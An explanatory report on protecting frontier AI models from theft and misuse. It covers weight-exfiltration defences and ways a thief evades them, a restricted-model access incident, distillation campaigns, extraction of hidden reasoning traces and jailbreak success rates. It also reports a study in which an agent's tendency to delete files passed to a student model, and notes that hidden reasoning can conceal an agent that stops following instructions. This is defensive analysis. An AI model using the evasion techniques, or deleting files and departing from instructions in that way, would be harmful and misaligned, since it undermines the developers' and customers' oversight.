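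The post's author, who disclaims expertise in security, gave the idea about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to gain physical access, and a 60% chance of being at least a useful line of defence. The main uncertainty was how much text the best models would produce, on which developers have the best information.

More recent work has tried to shrink the answers further. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) found that asking a model to rewrite its answers succinctly, and then compressing the rewrites, reduced them to 3 or 4% of their original size. The paper also tested a much more extreme method, in which a small model outside the protected area drafts an answer and improves it by putting ten yes-or-no questions to a large model inside. Only the replies, ten bits in total, have to leave. On problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger one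 had got right, this method corrected 7% to 72% of the answers, depending on the test.

In a control test, where the small model answered its own ten questions, it corrected 19% of its mistakes on a set of school maths problems, compared with 23% when the large model helped. It did better without help on a harder maths competition. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving the small model more time to work, and ten bits are not yet a substitute for a large model's answer.

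At least one developer has begun to use upload limits. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, published in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold the parameters and block suspicious traffic. The company expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make an undetected theft very difficult, but gave no figures. It also reported that setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to find out where its data was going.

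The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the top level of RAND's five-level security scale, goes further and calls for hardware that physically cannot send data faster than a set rate. This limit works even if every alarm fails. The standard warns that the limit depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and requires other controls where that isn't so. A single backup server that holds the parameters and has an unrestricted connection would also defeat the limit. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of measures for managing AI risks, a limit is effective only if it applies to every outgoing connection from every place that stores the parameters.

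### Checking answers by running them again

Besides capping how much data leaves, a developer can check whether the outgoing answers really came from the model. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues worked out how to do this for text.

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one with a random draw. Computers generate the draw from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat it and should get the same token. In the proposed system, the developer logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server re-runs a random sample of them. If a thief has altered the answers to carry hidden data, some tokens will not match the ones the server generates.

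Even answers with no hidden data can differ between runs, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. When the researchers sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, the answers diverged at about 5% of points. The checker has to tolerate such differences, so the thief can hide data only within them. The number of bits the thief can send with each token is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of acceptable tokens, which is zero if only one token is acceptable and one if two are. The sum over a whole answer is an upper limit for any method of hiding data, including methods that nobody has thought of yet.

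The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, checking cut the usable share of the output to less than 0.5%, which would slow a theft more than 200-fold.

The paper gives two different figures for the false-positive rate. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1%, while the introduction says 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. Because the rate applies to single tokens, an honest answer of 500 tokens would produce about five false alarms at 1%, whereas at 0.01% only one such answer in twenty would produce one. A security team might tolerate the lower rate, but would soon learn to ignore the alarms at the higher one.

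Checking the answers takes much less computation than writing them, because the trusted server can process a finished answer in one pass. It also needs to check only a random sample. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of containing at least one of them.

The guarantee holds only if the thief cannot corrupt the trusted server, alter the logs or predict which answers the server will check. Every outgoing message must also answer an incoming one, and nothing may leak through side channels such as the timing of messages. The paper is inconsistent about seeds. Its main account lets outside attackers choose them, but an appendix requires that no attacker can influence them.

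The hardest assumption to justify is probably that the trusted server is secure, since a developer that has lost control of its inference servers needs some reason to believe that this one is safe. Rinberg and colleagues reply that the trusted server can be simpler and slower than an inference server, and almost cut off from the network, because no customer is waiting for its output.

The method would not detect a model that leaked its own parameters in its ordinary answers, which matters for loss of control. The trusted copy would generate the same answers, so the check would pass.

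### Adding up weak evidence

An attacker who steals a model's weights slowly can leave so little trace in each answer that no single answer justifies an alarm. If the developer makes the alarm more sensitive, legitimate traffic will eventually trigger it. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addressed this problem by combining the evidence from many answers.

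Between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model, so the researchers could not simply count mismatches. They looked instead at how close the two tokens had been in the draw. A rounding difference could easily have swapped two tokens that were almost tied, but a mismatch is harder to explain innocently when one token was clearly ahead.

The monitor keeps a score that works like a gambler's stake. The score starts at 1, and each answer is a bet that suspicious mismatches are more common than they were in a trusted sample. The alarm goes off if the score reaches 200. If the traffic is honest, the bets break even or lose on average, so the chance of the score ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. With another 0.5% allowed for errors in measuring the trusted sample, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

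The researchers simulated a thief who didn't know the seeds and a stronger one who did and could therefore limit themselves to near-ties. They tested the stronger thief at three rates, from about 0.01 to 0.05 bits per token.

| Model | Thief without seeds: answers before the alarm (median) | Thief with seeds: share caught within 250 answers, from slowest to fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
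| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The monitor caught the thief without seeds every time and never raised a false alarm. It failed almost completely against the thief with seeds on the last two models. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Even when no theft was taking place, they produced three or four times as many mismatches as the other models, which made theft harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to conclude that the design caused the failure.

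One of those two, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is also the model behind the 200-fold slowdown. On that model, a careful thief who knows the seeds may go unnoticed, so the developer has to rely on the theft being slow. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a 1 TB model would take about 260 trillion tokens, or 16 trillion after 16-fold compression. In early 2024, OpenAI would have needed four or five months to generate 16 trillion tokens across all its services, based on the 100 billion words a day that Redwood Research's post attributes to Sam Altman. Services that produce more text today would allow a faster theft.

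The study also tested the earlier token-by-token rule from Rinberg and colleagues as an alarm. It went off on every honest stream in the first comparison and missed every thief without seeds. The test is a little unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the rule's scores into an alarm, and their upper limit on hidden data doesn't depend on having an alarm.

The guarantee about false alarms holds only while the prompts, hardware and software stay the same as when the developer took the trusted sample. A large provider changes all three often, so it would have to keep taking new samples. It would also have to be sure that no intruder was present when it took them, or the monitor would treat the theft as normal. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored this study and both papers led by Rinberg, which suggests that at least one leading developer takes the approach seriously.

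### A worked example

Suppose a 1 TB model runs on a service that sends out 1 TB a day, and the defender has a 1% chance each day of discovering the thief by some other means.

| Situation | Days needed | Thief's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Thief can use all outgoing data | 1 | 99% |
| Checking leaves 0.5% usable | 200 | 13% |
| Checking leaves 0.5% usable, and the thief compresses the model 16-fold | 12.5 | 88% |

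Compression undoes most of what the checking achieved. The defender would have to raise the daily chance of discovery from 1% to about 15% to bring the thief's chance of success back down to 13%.

The last row may be too pessimistic. If the developer already stores the model at 4 bits per parameter, shrinking it to 1.15 bits makes it only 3.5 times smaller, so the theft takes 57 days and succeeds 56% of the time. The first row is too optimistic, because no thief could use every outgoing bit without ruining the service. Against a thief who could use only a tenth of them, checking would slow the theft by a factor of less than 200.

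Slowing a theft protects the developer even if nobody discovers it. In the summer of 2026, the best open model was about four months behind the best US models. If copying the parameters took 200 days, the stolen model might be no better than the open models available by then. If it took 12.5 days, the thief would still have most of the four months left before open models caught up.

### Scrambled memory and marked copies

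The defences so far assume that the thief controls the server. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) addresses a thief who does not control it but can read the memory of its graphics chips from outside, for instance through a neighbouring machine in a rented data centre. Serving software normally stores the parameters in long, orderly blocks, which makes a raw copy of the memory easy to reassemble. CloakLM scatters the parameters instead. The researchers rebuilt 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time when it was in use. The model answered requests as quickly as before. CloakLM does not protect the parameters once an intruder has taken over the host computer, because that computer must keep track of where they are stored.

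Brown and colleagues also tried to protect the parameters themselves. Training a model to be harder to compress increased its compressed size by only 3 to 10%. They also tried constantly rearranging the parameters so that pieces copied at different times would not fit together, but this failed when they worked out how to undo the rearrangement.

The third was a forensic watermark, a hidden 128-bit label in the parameters that records when and where a particular copy was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it perfectly after further training on 1.2 million tokens. That was far less training than the repair in their compression experiments, which took between 50 million and a billion tokens. They also did not test whether a thief could remove the watermark on purpose.

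Like the watermark in Miqu, such a label can only help to trace a leak, and the developer must first obtain a copy of the stolen parameters. The developer could plausibly do so if the thief posts them online, but is unlikely to if an intelligence service keeps them secret.

### Ways around the network

The calculations above all assume that an intruder has already reached the parameters, and none of these studies estimates how likely that is. A success rate of 13% or 88% is therefore the chance that an intruder who is already inside, and has to use the network, will get the parameters out, rather than the overall chance that someone will steal a given model.

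Many thieves could use routes that Brown and colleagues' theft-time model leaves out. It excludes anyone who can plug a storage device into the server, although a pocket-sized drive can hold the 3.6 TB of parameters in their example. An employee with permission to copy the parameters might also use a valid login to move them to outside storage, without involving the inference servers. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks both seem to have happened through routes that the theft-time model doesn't cover.

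Backups are a particular weakness because they hold the same parameters as the inference servers, often on systems with different protections. Developers can encrypt them, but Rinberg and colleagues point out that someone who had copied an encrypted backup would then need to get only the key out of the main systems. The key is only a few hundred bits long, so upload limits designed for terabytes would not stop its theft. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor doesn't protect small secrets either.

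Redwood Research's post adds that intruders could leave the parameters in place and run the model without monitoring in the hacked data centre. It describes this as probably considerably less bad than a full theft, but still able to cause "huge problems". Upload limits would not prevent it, because the intruders would need to send out only the model's answers.

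## Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

An outsider with a working login can use a model's abilities without having its parameters. In April 2026, a handful of hobbyists gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. Nobody has reported that they copied the parameters or did any harm. But Anthropic was relying mainly on restricted access to prevent misuse of Mythos, and the restriction apparently failed on the day the company announced it.

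### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model so they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

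Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used Mythos to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Mythos also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Users needed little skill of their own. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic engineers with no formal security training set the model to work overnight and had complete, working exploits by morning. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, reported that a US official said in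 June that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during an authorised test.

Anthropic said it could not release such a model widely until it had better safeguards for detecting and blocking the most dangerous outputs. Two months later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that neither Anthropic nor, to the company's knowledge, any other developer had built robust enough safeguards. Defenders and attackers ask for much the same things, so a filter strict enough to stop an attacker would probably also have blocked the partners' defensive work. Anthropic therefore had to control who could use the model.

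### How the group got in

Almost everything known about the incident comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April. Bloomberg relied on one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal, and on documents, screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. By this account, a few members of a private Discord channel had been using Mythos regularly since 7 April. The channel's members look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search GitHub and other sites for details that developers have left exposed.

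The group needed a login and the model's online location. According to a longer extract from Bloomberg's article, posted on the technology news site Slashdot, the anonymous source already had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for a company that Bloomberg did not name. The group then guessed the location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Shane Fry of RunSafe Security, who described the guess as "just changing a model name".

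Correctly guessing where Mythos was located should not have been enough to gain access. A well-designed system checks who is making a request, and then whether that person may use what they requested. The contractor's login was genuine, so it would have passed the first check. The second check seems to have been missing or too broad, so that permission to evaluate some of Anthropic's models also worked for Mythos. This is an inference, because Anthropic has not described the fault, but anyone with proper permission to use Mythos would presumably have known its location. Such a fault would also explain how the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models, as the source claims.

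### The Mercor breach

According to Bloomberg's source, details of the naming format had come out in a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The breach started with LiteLLM, a free tool that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services and typically download millions of times a day. In March, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM that collected logins until someone found and removed it within hours. Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2 April 2026).

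Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records, and posted samples that appeared to include internal messages. If the claim is true, the thieves took more data than the 3.6 terabytes of parameters in the earlier example of a GPT-4-sized model. Mercor confirmed the breach but did not answer Fortune's questions about the gang's claims. Reports that its customers' datasets and secret projects had leaked remained unconfirmed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

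The Mercor breach probably mattered less to the Mythos incident than the contractor's login did. Someone whose job was to evaluate Anthropic's models may well have known the format of their names anyway, and model names were never meant to restrict access. The breach does show how far information about a developer can spread. Hackers attacked a software tool, which exposed a supplier, and within weeks a group with no reported connection to the hackers was using the leaked information.

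### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor's environment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The company said it had found no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The other details of the incident come from Bloomberg's source.

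| Question | Anthropic's statement | Bloomberg's source |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders use Mythos? | Investigating a report that they did | Yes, with a live demonstration |
| By what route? | A vendor's environment | A contractor's access and a guess |
| Since when? | Not stated | 7 April |
| For what? | Not stated | Simple websites and similar tasks, nothing to do with cybersecurity |
| Did they reach other unreleased models? | Not stated | Yes, several |

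The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos. The evidence that the group did nothing dangerous with it is much weaker, because it comes from one of the people involved. The others seem to have got in through that person's own login, which gave the source a strong reason to play the matter down. The source also said that the group chose harmless tasks partly to avoid detection by Anthropic, so good intentions may not have been the only reason for its restraint. Anthropic could presumably determine from its logs whether the group did anything dangerous.

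The access lasted at least two weeks. On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) still repeated Bloomberg's statement that the group had access. Only *US government suspects China-linked group accessed powerful AI model* (AI Pulse, 2026), a short summary of an article in The Verge, indicates that the access ended, reporting that it lasted two weeks "before being cut off". This would be consistent with Anthropic closing the route once Bloomberg asked about it, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence.

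### What changed afterwards

Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. It has not publicly named the vendor, explained the fault or said whether other people used the same route.

When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing on 2 June, it required each of them to meet its security requirements before getting access. The announcement did not list the requirements or mention the April incident. The requirements applied to the new partners, but the Discord group had come in through a vendor. The group used a computer system reserved for the small number of vendors who help Anthropic develop its models, according to AFP's report in Daily Sabah, *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a new programme with three levels of access. The security changes it published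 on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), responded to later incidents in which its models under test had got into real computer systems. Anthropic may have tightened its vendors' access without announcing it.

Events in June showed that a developer can completely withdraw a model it still controls. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for every user. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said it had been given 90 minutes. But this was a blunt remedy, and a British MP complained that hospitals had been using Fable 5 when it was switched off.

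### What a hostile group could have done

A hostile group with the same login would have faced few obstacles from the model itself. Mythos still had whatever refusal training Anthropic had given it, but the partners were using it to search for flaws and simulate attacks, so it had to carry out many of the requests a criminal would make. That training might have been more effective against requests about biological weapons. It is also unclear whether the unauthorised users reached one of the less protected versions that evaluators sometimes use.

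The partners' results allow a rough estimate of how many flaws a hostile group could have found in two weeks. About 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the eight weeks to 2 June, or some 25 per partner per week. At that rate, a hostile group would have found about 50 in two weeks. The true figure would probably be lower, because partners could examine their own private code, had teams of engineers and shared up to $100 million in usage credits, and many had started before April. But even a tenth of the partners' rate would yield five serious flaws, and a single flaw in widely used software may be enough to cause serious harm.

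Cutting off access would not have stopped an intruder from using those flaws. An attacker who has written down a flaw or saved a working exploit can use it until someone repairs the software. The developer can limit how much an intruder learns from the model by withdrawing it, so detecting the intrusion early is much more valuable than detecting it late. By contrast, someone who stole the model's parameters could keep finding new flaws for as long as the model was useful.

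A hostile group would also have been easier to notice. The hobbyists avoided hacking requests because they thought Anthropic might be watching for them, but an attacker would have had to make such requests. On a system built for evaluating models, however, hacking requests may look like routine testing.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* warns that unauthorised users might accidentally set off a loss-of-control incident by giving a very capable model a difficult goal and some freedom to act. Building simple websites carries little risk of this, but nobody was supervising the group or had approved its choice of tasks.

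### A minor lapse or a weak link

Jeff Brown, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), found the breach almost disappointingly ordinary and called it "supply chain 101 wearing an AI costume". On this reading, a contractor abused a login, some curious people played with a new model, and the remedy is to check permissions separately for each model. If so, a few hobbyists building websites did not reduce the head start that Glasswing was meant to give defenders.

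Others saw a failure of restricted release itself. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the controlled release had "failed at its weakest link". Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) pointed out that other groups might have got in unnoticed. (CISA, the US agency that helps to protect critical infrastructure, had not been given access.) David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got in, "it's already been breached by China". His conclusion doesn't follow, because the group had an insider's login. A state can recruit an insider too, but Lindner offered no evidence that China had.

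In June, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised it with the company. A press article reposted by the Office of Rep. Liccardo said that officials had also grown concerned about a South Korean telecommunications company to which Anthropic had given access. Neither report establishes that a second group gained unauthorised access.

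Lindner's better argument was that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos, which made a leak almost inevitable. If each person with access independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with 2,000 people and 55% with 8,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why a restricted release can fail even if no partner is especially careless.

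The April incident supports the more worrying reading, except that the weak link was a vendor, and Anthropic's announced list of partners did not include vendors. Anyone judging how restricted a model is would have to count evaluators, contractors and suppliers as well as approved customers. The harm seems to have been minor, but Anthropic's access controls were not the reason, since they would have admitted a criminal with the same login.

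Restricted access can still delay misuse while the number of users is small. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. With that many users, unauthorised people will certainly obtain some logins, and the developer will need safeguards that work against people who already have access.

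## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

The Discord group used its access to Mythos to build websites. A company with enough accounts can instead record a model's answers and train its own model on them. In 2026 the US government and several American developers accused Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale. These campaigns did not require stealing parameters, because the developers' own services sent out the answers, mostly to accounts that looked like ordinary customers' accounts.

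### How distillation works

To distil a teacher model into a student, a developer writes many prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as repairing faulty code. It sends them to the teacher and discards bad answers, such as code that doesn't run. The developer then trains the student, which has usually been pre-trained on ordinary text, on the remaining prompts and answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the student's parameters so that it becomes more likely to produce each token of the teacher's answer. After enough examples, the student also answers new prompts much as the teacher would.

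A teacher can also invent tasks for the student to practise on by reinforcement learning, or mark the student's attempts. It can also supply a reasoning trace (or chain of thought), the working that many models write out before their final answer. A trace includes abandoned attempts and corrections, so the student can learn the method as well as the answer.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Alpaca, the assistant that Stanford researchers made from LLaMA, was also a distilled model. The current dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

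Someone who copies a model's parameters gets all its abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test, while a distiller gets only what the prompts brought out and still needs a pre-trained student model and the chips to train it. But a distiller has far less data to move. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens of about four bytes each, 16 million exchanges come to 128 GB, less than 4% of the 3.6 TB in the earlier example of a GPT-4-sized model. All of that text is also genuine model output, so neither an upload limit nor re-running the answers would reveal the distillation.

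### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
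| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers, rewording replies on politically sensitive subjects |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers with large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

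The figures average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce. Anthropic detected the campaigns only when it compared accounts. Accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing had sent variations on the same prompt tens of thousands of times.

Anthropic was confident about who was responsible. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused.

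OpenAI and Google reported distillation attacks in the same month. Google's example involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. By September, Anthropic was reporting a campaign by Alibaba of 151 million exchanges, about nine times the February total, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of press coverage. Some of the seven companies used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys. Others bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers, or secretly passed their own customers' requests on to Claude.

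### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

They said the companies reached the models through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers that host the models, and aggregators that sell many models through one service and hide who is sending the requests. The companies also used "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that get around American developers' ban on customers in China, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of programmers to share. If a developer blocked one route, software switched the requests to another.

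The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. The disclosures do not quantify how much China's AI sector depends on the practice, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out. The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but they presented no direct evidence of state direction, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted. The advisory is not wholly independent of Anthropic's report. For example, both mention MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

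The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The oldest Claude model on the list came out in February 2025, so DeepSeek could have used only the older GPT models on the list to train the original R1. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, all after the period the agencies gave.

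Later versions explain part of this. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released new versions of V3, including V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. V3.2 could have learned from every model on the list, but R1's last update came before GPT-5 and the two latest Claude models. No version of V3 explains how DeepSeek could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by "mid-2025". The agencies most likely merged several campaigns and gave the wrong end date. Even so, the advisory provides no good reason to think that the original R1, whose low reported cost alarmed investors in American AI companies, learned anything from Claude.

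The list of 18 models for Moonshot counts Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and "Nano Banana" separately, though the second is a nickname for the first. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These oddities don't refute the accusation, but they suggest that the agencies may have worked from records of which models each company had used, and using a model doesn't prove that a company trained on its answers.

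### What 150,000 exchanges could add

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. At 2,000 tokens each, its 150,000 exchanges would contain 300 million tokens. According to its technical report, DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 50,000 times as many. The exchanges therefore cannot have been the source of the model's general knowledge or fluency.

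Post-training takes much less data, so the exchanges could have mattered more there. According to the same report, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on about 1.5 million examples, and 150,000 exchanges would be a tenth of that. Since as few as 1,000 distilled examples have been enough to produce a highly capable model, a well-chosen set of 150,000 could plausibly have improved a few skills.

If DeepSeek used Claude mainly to grade answers, the campaign would have covered fewer tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model typically attempts each task many times, and each attempt needs a grade. With 16 attempts per task, 150,000 grades would cover about 9,400 tasks.

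To measure the effect of the Claude data, DeepSeek would have to retrain the model without it. Anthropic's count is also a minimum, since it includes only the traffic Anthropic detected on Claude. The question of size matters less for Alibaba because, at the same average length, its 151 million exchanges would contain about 300 billion tokens, far more than a developer would normally use for fine-tuning.

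### The flaw in OpenAI's protection of reasoning

Reasoning traces are so useful for distillation that leading developers hide them. OpenAI gives API customers a summary and returns the full trace only in encrypted form. In August 2026, a paper known as "Stolen Thoughts" showed that outsiders could access such traces by feeding the encrypted version to a weaker model from the same company. Mascellino (2026) reports in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that the attack worked on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The paper also raised suspicions about some open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to The Stack's *Stolen valor*.

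OpenAI added protections that month. The security company Xint then recovered raw reasoning through a feature that condenses long conversations, which the protections did not cover. OpenAI confirmed the flaw, fixed it on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint argued that the flaw had made large-scale distillation possible, but did not report training a model on the reasoning it recovered.

Other people were already trying to extract the same protected reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that had been doing so since early July. The operators manipulated their conversations with the models rather than breaking encryption or getting into a database.

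OpenAI has since reported that, in its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI's service now drops a reasoning trace if someone edits an earlier part of the conversation, and scans the instructions a model sends to other software for leaked reasoning.

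Hiding a model's reasoning traces does not stop distillation, however. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write a plausible trace from a question, its final answer and any available summary of the reasoning. Student models trained on these synthetic traces became substantially better at reasoning. A distiller without the real traces can therefore still make usable substitutes, though this takes more effort and the student may learn less from them.

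O'Shei objects that hiding a model's reasoning also creates a safety risk. Before an AI agent deletes something, the customer running it can often see in its reasoning that it has stopped following instructions. A summary might leave that out. OpenAI can still monitor the full reasoning, but the customer, who knows what the agent was supposed to do, cannot.

### What passes from teacher to student

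The safety argument against unauthorised distillation is that it copies a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety body, makes this argument in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Anthropic wrote that dangerous capabilities could spread "with many protections stripped out entirely". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, went further in an April memo, claiming that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

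The claim is certainly right for filters, monitoring and account checks, which run outside the teacher model. It is less clearly right for refusals, because the student's developer can add its own. Z.ai evidently added refusals or kept some of its teachers', since GLM-5.3 refused most of the clearly harmful requests before Anthropic modified it.

Such refusals can be easy to get around. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat refusals) got the updated R1 to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The safety argument predicts this result, but the test doesn't show that distillation was the cause, because a company that trained a model entirely on its own data and spent little on safety would get the same result. These companies also publish the parameters of most of their models,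 so users can remove the refusals anyway.

The evidence on dangerous abilities is more mixed. A student model can't learn to make a pathogen from the answers of a teacher that refuses to discuss it. But cyberattacks draw on coding and agent skills, which the campaigns against Claude mainly targeted. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and found that those given exact reasoning traces did better than those given summaries. That is a good reason to protect the traces, but it doesn't show how close either group came to matching the teacher.

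Kimi K3 is a rough test outside the laboratory. In July 2026 Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). But K3 did far worse than the best closed models in the US and UK institutes' hacking tests. If Moonshot did distil Fable, K3 did not gain the most dangerous hacking skills from it.

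GLM-5.3, released a month later, is a stronger candidate. It came close to Mythos in Anthropic's tests, and the agencies alleged that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai's own research could also explain much of the model's ability, and nobody outside the company can tell how much came from research and how much from distillation.

A student may also pick up behaviour that its developer did not intend to copy. Jacob Dang, Brian Xie and Omar Younis built a teacher agent with a strong tendency to delete files. They trained a student only on records of the teacher performing safe, unrelated tasks, after removing every keyword related to deletion. The student still acquired the tendency, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. In principle, a teacher's caution might pass to a student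 in the same hidden way.

Traits probably don't pass between competitors' models through seemingly unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that they did when the teacher and student had started from the same base model, but not when the base models differed. Claude and Kimi have different base models.

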